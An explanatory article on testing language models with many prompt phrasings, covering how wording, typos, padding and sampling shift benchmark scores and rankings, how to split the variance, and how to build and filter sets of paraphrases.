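# Testing language models with many prompt phrasings: how many are needed, and how to detect repetitive or generic answers

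## What varying the prompt can test

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text in reply to another text, called the prompt. To find out what a model can do, people give it questions or tasks and grade the replies. A standard collection of such questions is called a benchmark. Testers usually word each question only one way, but replies depend on wording as well as content, so a second tester who words the same question differently may get a different result. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proposed what it called multi-prompt evaluation, which means asking the model a question in several wordings and studying the whole set of answers.

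Here is one question in four wordings, with answers invented for illustration.

| Phrasing | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | How many days are there from 3 March to 17 March, counting both dates? | 15 |
| B | A booking starts on 3 March and ends on 17 March. If both dates count, how many days does it cover? | 15 |
| C | Period: 3 March – 17 March (inclusive). Number of days: | 14 |
| D | Counting the first day and the last, how many days long is the period from 3 March to 17 March? | 15 |

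The correct answer is 15 for every phrasing. Someone who tried only phrasing C would report that the model miscounts inclusive dates, while someone who tried only A would report that it doesn't. Both wanted to know how the model handles the item, meaning the question itself however it is worded, but each tested only one phrasing. Few people care how a model handles one specific format, such as a date range with a dash in the middle and a colon at the end.

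*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 100 times with each wording. Opening with "Please answer the following question" instead of "I order you to answer the following question" changed the share of correct answers by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across all 198 questions, the two openings produced about the same share of correct answers.

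A test with one prompt is therefore a sample of one from a large pool of wordings that would have served equally well. The tester cannot tell from it whether that prompt's result was typical or how much results vary across the other wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, to frame the problem as how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to other conditions the researcher would have accepted just as readily. For a company that will run one fixed prompt in its product, however, it is right to test that exact wording.

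### Items, phrasings and runs

The results of a multi-prompt test fit in a table with a row for each item and a column for each phrasing. Each cell covers several runs, or calls to the model, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Each cell in the invented table below gives the number of correct answers in five runs.

| Item | Phrasing A | Phrasing B | Phrasing C | Phrasing D | Share correct |
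|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 80% |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| Share correct | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The four phrasings all average 72%, but wording changes the results on individual items. Item 2 always fails under C, item 3 nearly always fails under B, and item 4 is never right under A but always right under B. The averages match only because losses on some items cancel gains on others, so four testers who each used one phrasing might well conclude that wording makes no difference. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in real data. On 511 questions about common misconceptions, a small open model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% both with the original wordings and when graded on its most frequent result across paraphrases.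 Yet the grade (right, wrong or not attempted) differed between the two for 23% of the questions.

The model gets item 5 right about half the time under every phrasing, so rewording it would not help. The answer changes between runs of the same prompt. With one run per cell, item 5 would look much like item 4.

Varying the prompt is also informative when a model fails under every phrasing. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, in six phrasings, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Six of the seven models favoured walking under all six phrasings. An error that appears under all six is unlikely to be due to the wording of any one of them, which a test with a single prompt could not have shown.

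Testers who compare models build one such table for each model. In Kishore's simulated example, three models rate 120 pieces of student writing, using four phrasings of the scoring instructions and five runs per cell, for 7,200 ratings in all.

### Kinds of prompt change

Five kinds of change cover most of what testers try.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | "Reply with a number only" becomes "Give just the figure" |
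| Reworded question | "How many days are there from…" becomes "How long, in days, is the period from…" |
| Layout and punctuation | A line break replaces a colon, or quotation marks surround the question |
| Typing errors | "How mnay days are tehre from…" |
| Added context | "You are an experienced travel agent" comes before the question |

How one reads the table depends on whether the template or the individual questions were reworded. Most benchmarks keep their instructions in a template, which Mizrahi and colleagues define as a string with placeholders for the individual questions. A new template changes every item in the same way, so each column corresponds to one template, and its average is that template's score. When the questions themselves are reworded, the second paraphrase of item 1 has nothing in particular in common with the second paraphrase of item 5, so "column B" is only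 a label. It then still makes sense to compare results within a row, but mostly not between columns.

The size of the change also varies within each kind. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) pads prompts with five extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end. Its default setting for typing errors gives every word a 50% chance of getting one, which makes the prompt messier than most users would send. Faghih and colleagues use milder paraphrases that reorder clauses, swap in safe synonyms or shift the tone from formal to casual.

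All this assumes that the change preserves the prompt's meaning, so that the task and its correct answer stay the same. Romanou and colleagues require that the expected answer not change and that no information needed to answer be lost. Even small edits can fail this test. Splitting the words in "greater than" can damage the logic of a question, and in one scenario from Li and colleagues, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the right action, because a person can carry a lamp. They make that edit on purpose, to see whether a model's answer follows the facts. That is a good test, but its results should not be grouped with those from rewordings, because it measures something different.

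Added context is the hardest kind of variation to judge. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gave the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six conditions, with 20 runs of each. The bare question scored 0%, as did the question with a role description in front. Details about the user's car and where it was parked brought the score to 30%, an instruction to reason through situation, task, action and result brought it to 85%, and everything together brought it to 100%. The correct answer is "drive" throughout, so all six conditions pass the practical test. But the parking details give the model a hint and the reasoning instruction gives it a method, so a tester who counted them as phrasings would be measuring the effect of help. The role description could more fairly be counted as a phrasing. Kishore treats the choice of which wordings to allow as a decision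 about what the test measures, which no statistic can settle. In a scoring task, for example, a paraphrase that adds a criterion measures something different.

### Sampling and temperature

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the tester has to separate this variation from the effect of wording. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model picks each next token (a word or a piece of one). Above zero, the model picks at random, in proportion to probabilities that the setting adjusts, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token. This removes sampling variation by design, but the answer depends on wording just as much, because the prompt determines which token is most probable.

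Outputs can vary even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs of gpt-4o-mini and 9% of runs of llama3.1-8b. Altered prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%. These counts include any difference in the text, so many of the differing outputs may have given the same answer. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with the load. Batch size can affect how the arithmetic rounds, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is selected.

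Many testers can no longer set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let the user set it. Testers can instead repeat each prompt to see how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, has one mode that sends an identical prompt between three and twenty times and another that makes small changes to the prompt, such as adding "please". How much the repeats vary depends on the task. In the GPT-5 study, the overall success rate stayed close to 96% in all three runs.

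### Two uses of the table

Testers vary prompts for two purposes, and differences between phrasings mean something different for each. The first is to estimate a score or a behaviour, such as the share of questions a model gets right or the rate at which it refuses requests. Here the differences are usually error, and averaging over phrasings reduces it. But the people who will use the model also word their questions differently, and for them the instability is a defect worth reporting separately.

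The second use is to examine open-ended answers, such as stories, slogans and advice. No single answer is correct for these tasks, and Faghih and colleagues grant that variability can be desirable. Too little variability can be a fault. If a model is asked twenty times to name a new bakery and gives the same name eighteen times, it is repeating itself, and the tester can see this by comparing runs within one cell. Answers can also be generic. For example, a model's advice to a nurse thinking of changing careers might suit a student choosing a course, or nearly anyone else, equally well. A generic answer can look good alone, and the tester can detect it only by comparing cells from different rows. Measuring sameness requires more than right-or-wrong grades, but it uses the same table.

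### The basic statistics

For the first use a tester needs a few terms, and the invented table supplies the numbers.

The *mean* is the sum of the values divided by the number of values. The five items have shares of 100, 75, 80, 55 and 50%, so their mean is 72%.

The *standard deviation* measures how far the values typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For the five items, the standard deviation is about 20 percentage points if we divide the sum of the squared distances by four instead of five, as is usual with small samples.

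The *standard error* estimates how far the mean would typically move if you repeated the test on a fresh set of items. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, here 20.2/√5, or about 9 points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around the mean, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the test. With many items, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean. With only five, the multiplier rises to 2.78 and the interval goes from 47% to 97%, so five items establish very little. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a more realistic example. A model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark has a standard error of about 4 points, so the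 interval extends roughly 8 points either way.

A tester can easily get too small a standard error by counting runs instead of items. The invented table contains 100 runs, and the formula for 100 independent right-or-wrong answers gives 4.5 points, half the figure above. But the 20 runs on item 1 all share that item's ease, so they are not 20 separate pieces of evidence about how the model would do on new questions. Wang makes the related point that rerunning a benchmark on the same questions shows only the noise from generating answers and misses the noise from the choice of questions. A standard error is hard to interpret unless the tester says which of the runs, phrasings and items would be new if the test were repeated.

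The variance also shows where the spread comes from, because it splits into parts that add up. Romanou and colleagues derive the split for exactly this kind of table, scoring each run 1 if correct and 0 if not:

total variance = variance between items + variance between phrasings of an item + variance between runs of a phrasing

In the invented table, the total variance of 0.202 (dividing by n, not n − 1) is made up of 0.033 from items (16%), 0.105 from phrasing (52%) and 0.064 from runs (32%). Phrasing has the largest share even though all four column averages were identical. Its share is slightly too high, because some random variation remains in each cell's average after five runs. The overestimate would be much larger with one run per cell, because the effects of phrasing and runs could not be separated and most of the 32% would be counted as sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues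 made only one run per cell, so they present their figures for prompt sensitivity as upper bounds.

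## What experiments show about relying on one prompt

### Early studies

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. Faghih and colleagues report that this moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. The result is some of the most striking evidence that how a prompt is written matters, though 76 points was the extreme case and the models tested are now years out of date.

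Mizrahi and colleagues then ran a much larger study, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million instances. Most of the models were open ones with at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. For each of 25 tasks, they tried around 200 paraphrases of the instruction template, testing each paraphrase on 100 examples. The choice of template changed which model came out on top. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%.

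To measure agreement across all the templates at once, they used a statistic called Kendall's W. Each of *m* templates ranks *n* models, Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives, and R̄ is the mean of those sums:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. If two templates rank three models A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the rank sums are 4, 5 and 9, and W is 0.78. W can therefore be fairly high even when templates disagree about which model is best. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

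Some of this disagreement would have appeared even if wording had no effect. A score on 100 examples has a standard error of up to 5 points, so models with close scores will swap places by chance. T0pp's fall from first to ninth also comes from comparing the two templates that disagreed most, out of roughly 15,000 possible pairs. The reasoning tasks required an exact match with the expected answer, which can make models seem more sensitive to wording than they are. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because the templates produced statistically significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks.

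A year later, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite result on rankings in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had a model write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. The order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, stayed above 0.9 on every benchmark.

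The two results may differ because the teams varied different parts of the prompt. One team varied the template, which applies to every item, so a template that a model handles badly lowers its whole score. Lunardi and colleagues kept the template fixed and reworded each question. They then drew a random version of each question, repeated the draw 1,000 times and ranked the models by their median scores. Over thousands of items, the helpful and harmful wordings largely cancelled out. The models' average accuracies also ranged widely, from 24% (about what guessing gives) to 87%, which made their order less likely to change. A ranking that stays the same when the questions are reworded may therefore still depend on the template.

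Even in this reassuring study, the average model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions. Scores also tended to fall on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark of general and academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse than on the original questions, and only one did better.

### Losses from four kinds of change

Romanou and colleagues ran the broadest test on newer models, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Six of their benchmarks had multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, logic, mathematics and common misconceptions. In two others, the models wrote short programs and solved school mathematics problems.

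They changed the prompts in 15 ways, which fall into four groups. They added word-level noise, including typing errors, missing short words, stray spaces, and words run together or split apart. They padded the prompts with surrounding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. They added context by giving the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording. Finally, they used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or rewording them freely.

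The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
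| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 6.5 points when the prompt contained runs of stray spaces, but by only 0.2 when the spaces were around punctuation. The six kinds of word-level noise lowered its score by 3.2 points on average. The test prompts also contained more noise than most real prompts do.

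Paraphrasing harmed scores the least for almost every model, and it slightly raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models. This is reassuring about ordinary rewording, but a language model wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. People's own rewordings could be harder.

GPT-5 is the exception, though the size of its loss under paraphrase is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, which overlaps with the interval of 0 to 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 also lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding, even when the change was only a few spaces around punctuation, so the problem does not seem specific to paraphrase. The model ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures don't measure how it performs with more reasoning.

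Losses were sometimes far larger on tasks that required a written solution. Word-level noise cut Qwen 3 32B's success at writing programs from 37% to 1%, because the model copied the broken spelling into its code. A variable called "number" became "numbe r", and the program would not run. This failure matters to anyone who relies on the model for code, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understood the task. Padding cut the same model's score on school mathematics from 65% to 20%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost under 5 points. Added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 12 points.

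The effects of prompt changes can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen 3 8B on MMLU with two changes at once, some pairs lowered its score by about 45 points, and the order in which they applied the changes affected the result.

### The prompt's share of the variance

Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. With only one run for each pairing of item and prompt, the three-part split of the variance reduces to an item part and a prompt part. Scores are either 0 or 1, so an item that the model gets right under a share *p* of the prompts contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the prompt part. This contribution is zero when all the prompts lead to the same result and highest, at 0.25, when half of them lead to a correct answer. The prompt part is the average of these contributions across items. The total variance on a benchmark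 is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy over all items and prompts.

For most of the open models, the prompt part was roughly half of the total variance. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it was more than a quarter. Half is a large share. A model with 80% accuracy has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The prompt part would be half of that, 0.08, if the model answered 64% of the items correctly under every prompt, 4% incorrectly under every prompt, and the remaining 32% correctly under only half of the prompts.

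Because the tests used single runs, these shares are upper bounds, and probably looser ones for GPT-5 than for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature zero. The share also depends on which changes a tester makes to the prompts. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that more typing errors would raise it, so their figure applies to their particular mix of noise, padding, context and paraphrase, not to ordinary rewording alone.

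### Close rankings

For the six open models, a single change to the prompts altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This counts any alteration at all, even two neighbours trading places. Spearman's rank correlation gives a better idea of the size of the changes. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If two neighbouring models in a ranking of six swap places, the correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.94. Paraphrasing the prompt gave average correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Padding the prompt changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Rankings changed less when the prompt included a few worked examples, but even the mildest changes altered the order on about half of the tasks.

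Paraphrasing the prompts reversed the order of the two large Llama models. With the original prompts, Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 70B by 66.4% to 64.7%. Under all three kinds of paraphrase, Llama 3.1 70B led by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Neither score changed much, but the gap was small enough for a modest shift to reverse it. A leaderboard that used only the original wording would have placed Llama 3.3 70B ahead, with no sign that the order depended on phrasing.

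### Flips that cancel out

Averages can also stay the same while individual answers change, as happened with Qwen 3 1.7B. Faghih and colleagues tested that model and 12 others on four datasets: obscure facts (SimpleQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). They reworded each question several times and used settings meant to remove random sampling. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the rewordings. They also counted how many sets of rewordings produced at least two different results.

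Average accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting results. The next table shows how both can be true. Its "lost" and "gained" columns are calculated from the flip rates that Faghih and colleagues report. All figures are percentages of items.

| Model and dataset | Correct, original wording | Correct, most common result | Lost | Gained | Mismatch | Sets with a conflict |
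|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 62.4 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | 93.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 15.1 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording. When each question was scored by its most common result across phrasings instead, 11.3% of those questions changed to wrong or unanswered, a loss of 4.3% of all questions (0.383 × 0.113). Of the rest, 7.2% became correct, a gain of 4.4% (0.617 × 0.072). Accuracy rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, although nearly 9% of the questions switched between correct and not correct.

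The mismatch rate in that row is higher, at 13.9%, because another 5% of items moved between "wrong" and "not attempted". The smallest Qwen 3 model got no SimpleQA questions right in any wording, yet its mismatch rate was 9%, nearly all of it from questions where it guessed under one wording and declined under another. The difference between a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance matters to users, but that 9% is not evidence that the model's knowledge changes with the wording.

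The share of sets with a conflict is harder to compare between studies because it grows with the number of phrasings. If a model had an independent 5% chance of error on each of nine versions of a question, about 37% of the sets would contain a conflict (1 − 0.95⁹). Lunardi and colleagues found that each added paraphrase lowered the share of questions with a consistent answer.

Faulty paraphrases may account for some of the remaining instability in strong models. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with 92.4% of the automatic checks that a paraphrase asked the same thing as the original. When Faghih and colleagues required two models to approve every paraphrase, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's rate halved to 1.4%. GPT-3.5's rate stayed near 13%. The pattern they describe still holds under the stricter check, but when a strong model fails on one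 wording out of nine, it is worth reading that wording before drawing a conclusion.

### Larger models and reasoning

Faghih and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more consistent. The mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 4.1% for the largest (32 billion). On TruthfulQA it fell from 21.9% to 13.7%.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers usually helped too. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the mismatch rate at every model size, to 9.5% for the largest. On SimpleQA, though, it raised the rate for four of the six sizes, including the largest, where the rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. This is probably because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts that the Qwen models seldom know. Reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, and a longer chain of guesses gives its answers more chances to diverge.

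Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to errors in the prompt. Typing errors, missing words and stray spaces lowered its score by 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. Reasoning also raised accuracy overall, so a tester who looked only at the scores might overestimate how much it reduced this sensitivity.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied how changes to a prompt affect models internally. They split the score a model gives the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, then measured how much those contributions changed after trivial edits to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Across 50 open models, the contributions changed less in larger models and in those with additional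 training on example answers. But even when the final answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important contributions changed substantially. An unchanged answer may therefore be less stable than it looks, although these internal changes don't harm a user unless the answer changes.

### Answers about values

The same problem affects tests that have no right answer. Researchers sometimes give language models questions from international surveys on religion, trust or abortion, and then compare the models with countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked how much of a model's position in such a comparison is noise. They gave ten survey questions to 12 models, using 30 versions of the opening instructions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. Separately, they repeated one fixed prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers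 that start off the sampling. For each model and question they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across phrasings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. Above 1, a model's own variation is larger than the typical difference between models, so a single answer can't establish much about how that model differs from the others. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations that they could score. GPT-4o was over the line on six questions out of ten, and its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini on only two. Tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map that researchers use to compare national values, about as far as some countries are from each other.

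The count of 49 depends partly on the formula. Suppose a model's answers have a spread of 0.5 across seeds and 1.0 across phrasings, and the spread between models is 1.2. Adding the two kinds of noise and dividing by the spread between models gives a ratio of 1.25, which fails the test. Independent sources of noise normally combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.93 and passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition deliberately, as an upper bound, but their method understates sampling noise for the commercial models and records none for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

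The 30 versions also may not all mean the same thing. The survey questions stayed fixed, but the instructions told the model to answer as an average human being, a typical person or a world citizen, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. A world citizen might reasonably feel less national pride, so some of the variation may be a sensible response to a different request. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of wording would keep the persona the same.

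Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked in 30 versions of a prompt to rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answer to the first version differed from its answers to 25 of the other 29. The standard deviation was only 1.2 points, so most of the changes were small. The general region of the scale was therefore fairly steady, but the exact number from one prompt is weak evidence of the model's opinion. The models' exact coordinates on the overall map are also uncertain, but all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the half that stands for self-expression over survival, the half associated with Western countries.

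### When one prompt is enough

For a strong model and questions with clear answers, one sensible prompt often gives a usable average, to within about five points. It can also distinguish models whose scores are far apart. Qwen 3 32B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 38 points on the original multiple-choice prompts, and its worst average under any of the 15 changes was 27 points above the smaller model's best. One prompt can't establish whether a model knows a particular fact, or whether it is better than one that scores two points lower.

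The newest models in these accuracy tests are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and companies have since released stronger ones. If the trend with model size continues, prompt wording should matter less for the stronger models on questions that are easy for them. This is much less certain for questions near the limit of their ability, which are usually the ones testers care about.

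## Building a set of phrasings

Before rewording a prompt, the tester writes down the task, facts, answer format and scoring rule that every phrasing must keep. For the earlier question "How many days are there from 3 March to 17 March, counting both dates?", the list contains the two dates, the instruction to count both, an answer in whole days, and a rule that accepts only 15, in digits or in words.

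The list can be much longer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models whether they would deal first with a living creature or an object. The model that reworded its questions was told to keep the setting, the numbers, the length of exposure and the order of the two options, and not to add hazards, moral rules or a third option. Open-ended tasks need a list too. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' imagined creatures are, varies the verb ("imagine", "picture") and the noun ("creature", "organism"). Its rewordings avoid "extraterrestrial", which would make the request for something unfamiliar explicit, and "animal", which would narrow the choice.

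### Which wordings the result should cover

The tester also has to decide which population of wordings the result is about. Three are common.

| Population | Question the test answers | The date question in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' messages | How well will the model serve its users? | days 3 march to 17 march inclusive |
| Any reasonable instruction | Would another careful tester get the same score? | Give the number of days from 3 March to 17 March, including both. |
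| Noisy typing | How much harm do typing errors do? | How mnay days are tehre from 3 March to 17 March, countng both dates? |

A test of how a model handles users' messages needs a different set of phrasings from a test of reasonable instructions. Users often write fragments, so twenty well-formed sentences are a poor sample of their messages. Their wording also varies widely. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) cites studies of search users that found over fifty different queries for a single information need. Fragments don't belong in a test of reasonable instructions, because few researchers would write one into a benchmark.

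For noisy typing, the wording stays the same and only the typing errors vary. Ideally, they occur as often as they do in users' own messages. The errors must not change the facts in the question. Romanou and colleagues blocked typing errors inside equations, and the date question needs the same protection because swapping the digits of 17 would change the date to 71 March.

### Where to get candidates

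Candidate phrasings can come from people, logs of real messages, a language model or combinations of layout features. Layout is the easiest to handle. Three separators, two styles of capitals and four positions for the instruction give 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 prompts with the same words. Layout changes seldom alter the meaning, but a date format can, since 3/4 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. A set that varies only the layout shows only how much layout matters.

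Most studies use a language model to reword prompts because it can produce hundreds of versions in minutes. But its wordings may be cleaner and more alike than people's. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) gave 15 researchers and 15 models the same guidelines for writing prompts that ask a model whether a document is relevant to a search. Twelve prompts from each group were usable, and the researchers' wording was more varied.

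They then measured how closely a model's judgments matched official human ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o made yes-or-no judgments, agreement averaged 0.43 with the model-written prompts and 0.27 with the human ones. The variance was 0.003 for the model-written prompts and 0.098 for the human ones (standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.31). Human prompts gave the larger variance in eight of nine comparisons, though some differences were tiny, and the two groups tied when GPT-4o graded relevance on a four-point scale. The researchers wrote their prompts from scratch, so the prompts probably differed in substance as well as wording. A standard deviation of 0.31 around a mean of 0.27 also suggests that a few of them failed outright. The effect of wording alone is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 0.05 and 0.31.

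*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) compared human rewrites of questions with machine-made changes, using systems that look up documents before answering. On questions that require combining several facts, one system got 59% right with the original wording, 46% with artificial spelling errors and 43% with human rewrites. Human rewrites lowered accuracy more than spelling errors did in three of the four systems in that comparison. Some of the loss may come from the document search, which can fail when a rewrite drops a useful keyword, so a model answering without search might lose less.

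A model asked to write like a user still writes differently from real users. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Telling the model to be terse changed such statistics, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated customers too wordy, too polite and too forthcoming with details, which can make the model under test look more competent than it is. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points to a better option, UserLM, a model trained on the users' side of logged conversations. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found that even UserLM put nearly twice as many details, such as ID numbers, into each message as real customers did.

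Model-written paraphrases can still detect sensitivity. Mizrahi and colleagues repeated their analysis with 7 to 12 hand-written templates for each of 14 tasks and found similar instability. Model-written paraphrases are less reliable for measuring the size of the effect, and Faghih and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound. For a claim about real users, logged messages are the best source. The tester can find messages that make the same kind of request and substitute the test item's details. For a claim about reasonable instructions, a good compromise is to have several people write prompts independently and then have a model expand the collection.

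### Filtering out changed meanings

Faghih and colleagues describe an unusually thorough pipeline. They give GPT-4.1-mini a question and one cue for rewording it. The cue is either a structural tip, such as changing the sentence opener or switching between active and passive, or one of seven tones, including polite, confident and inquisitive. Varying the cue encourages different kinds of rewording.

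A word count then removes near-copies of the original:

overlap = words shared with the original / words in the shorter of the two texts

A candidate stays only if its overlap is below 0.8. Here is how five invented candidates for the date question would fare.

| Candidate | Overlap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| How many days are there between 3 March and 17 March, counting both dates? | 12/14 = 0.86 | Reject: almost a copy |
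| A booking starts on 3 March and ends on 17 March. If both dates count, how many days does it cover? | 9/14 = 0.64 | Keep |
| How many days pass between 3 March and 17 March? | 7/10 = 0.70 | Reject: the answer is now 14 |
| 3 March and 17 March are 14 days apart. How many days is that, counting both dates? | 11/14 = 0.79 | Reject: it does most of the work |
| days 3 march to 17 march inclusive | 6/7 = 0.86 | Fails the overlap rule, but is valid |

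The third candidate is the most dangerous because it is fluent, contains both dates and passes the overlap rule, but omits "counting both dates". A model that answers 14, which is correct for this phrasing, would be marked wrong, and the tester would record the result as sensitivity to wording.

Two further checks are meant to catch such cases. First, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions are interchangeable, with no constraint added or removed. It may miss its own mistakes, because it also wrote the paraphrase. A separate, smaller model then estimates whether each text follows from the other, and the pair must score at least 0.75 in each direction. Both directions are needed because a paraphrase that drops a constraint can still follow from the original. "How many days pass between 3 March and 17 March?" arguably follows from the original question, but "counting both dates" can't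 be recovered from the shorter one.

Finally, five people checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs for school mathematics, 94.6% for competition mathematics, 96.9% for obscure facts and 98.0% for common misconceptions. If the disagreements are all faulty paraphrases that the pipeline accepted, a set of 20 paraphrases would contain 0.4 to 1.5 faulty ones on average. About 79% of sets would contain at least one at the lowest agreement rate (1 − 0.924²⁰), and about 33% at the highest.

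Requiring a second model's approval raised agreement on school mathematics to about 97.7% but left fewer paraphrases. The average number per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 when the second judge was GPT-5, and to 4.37 when it was GPT-5.4-mini.

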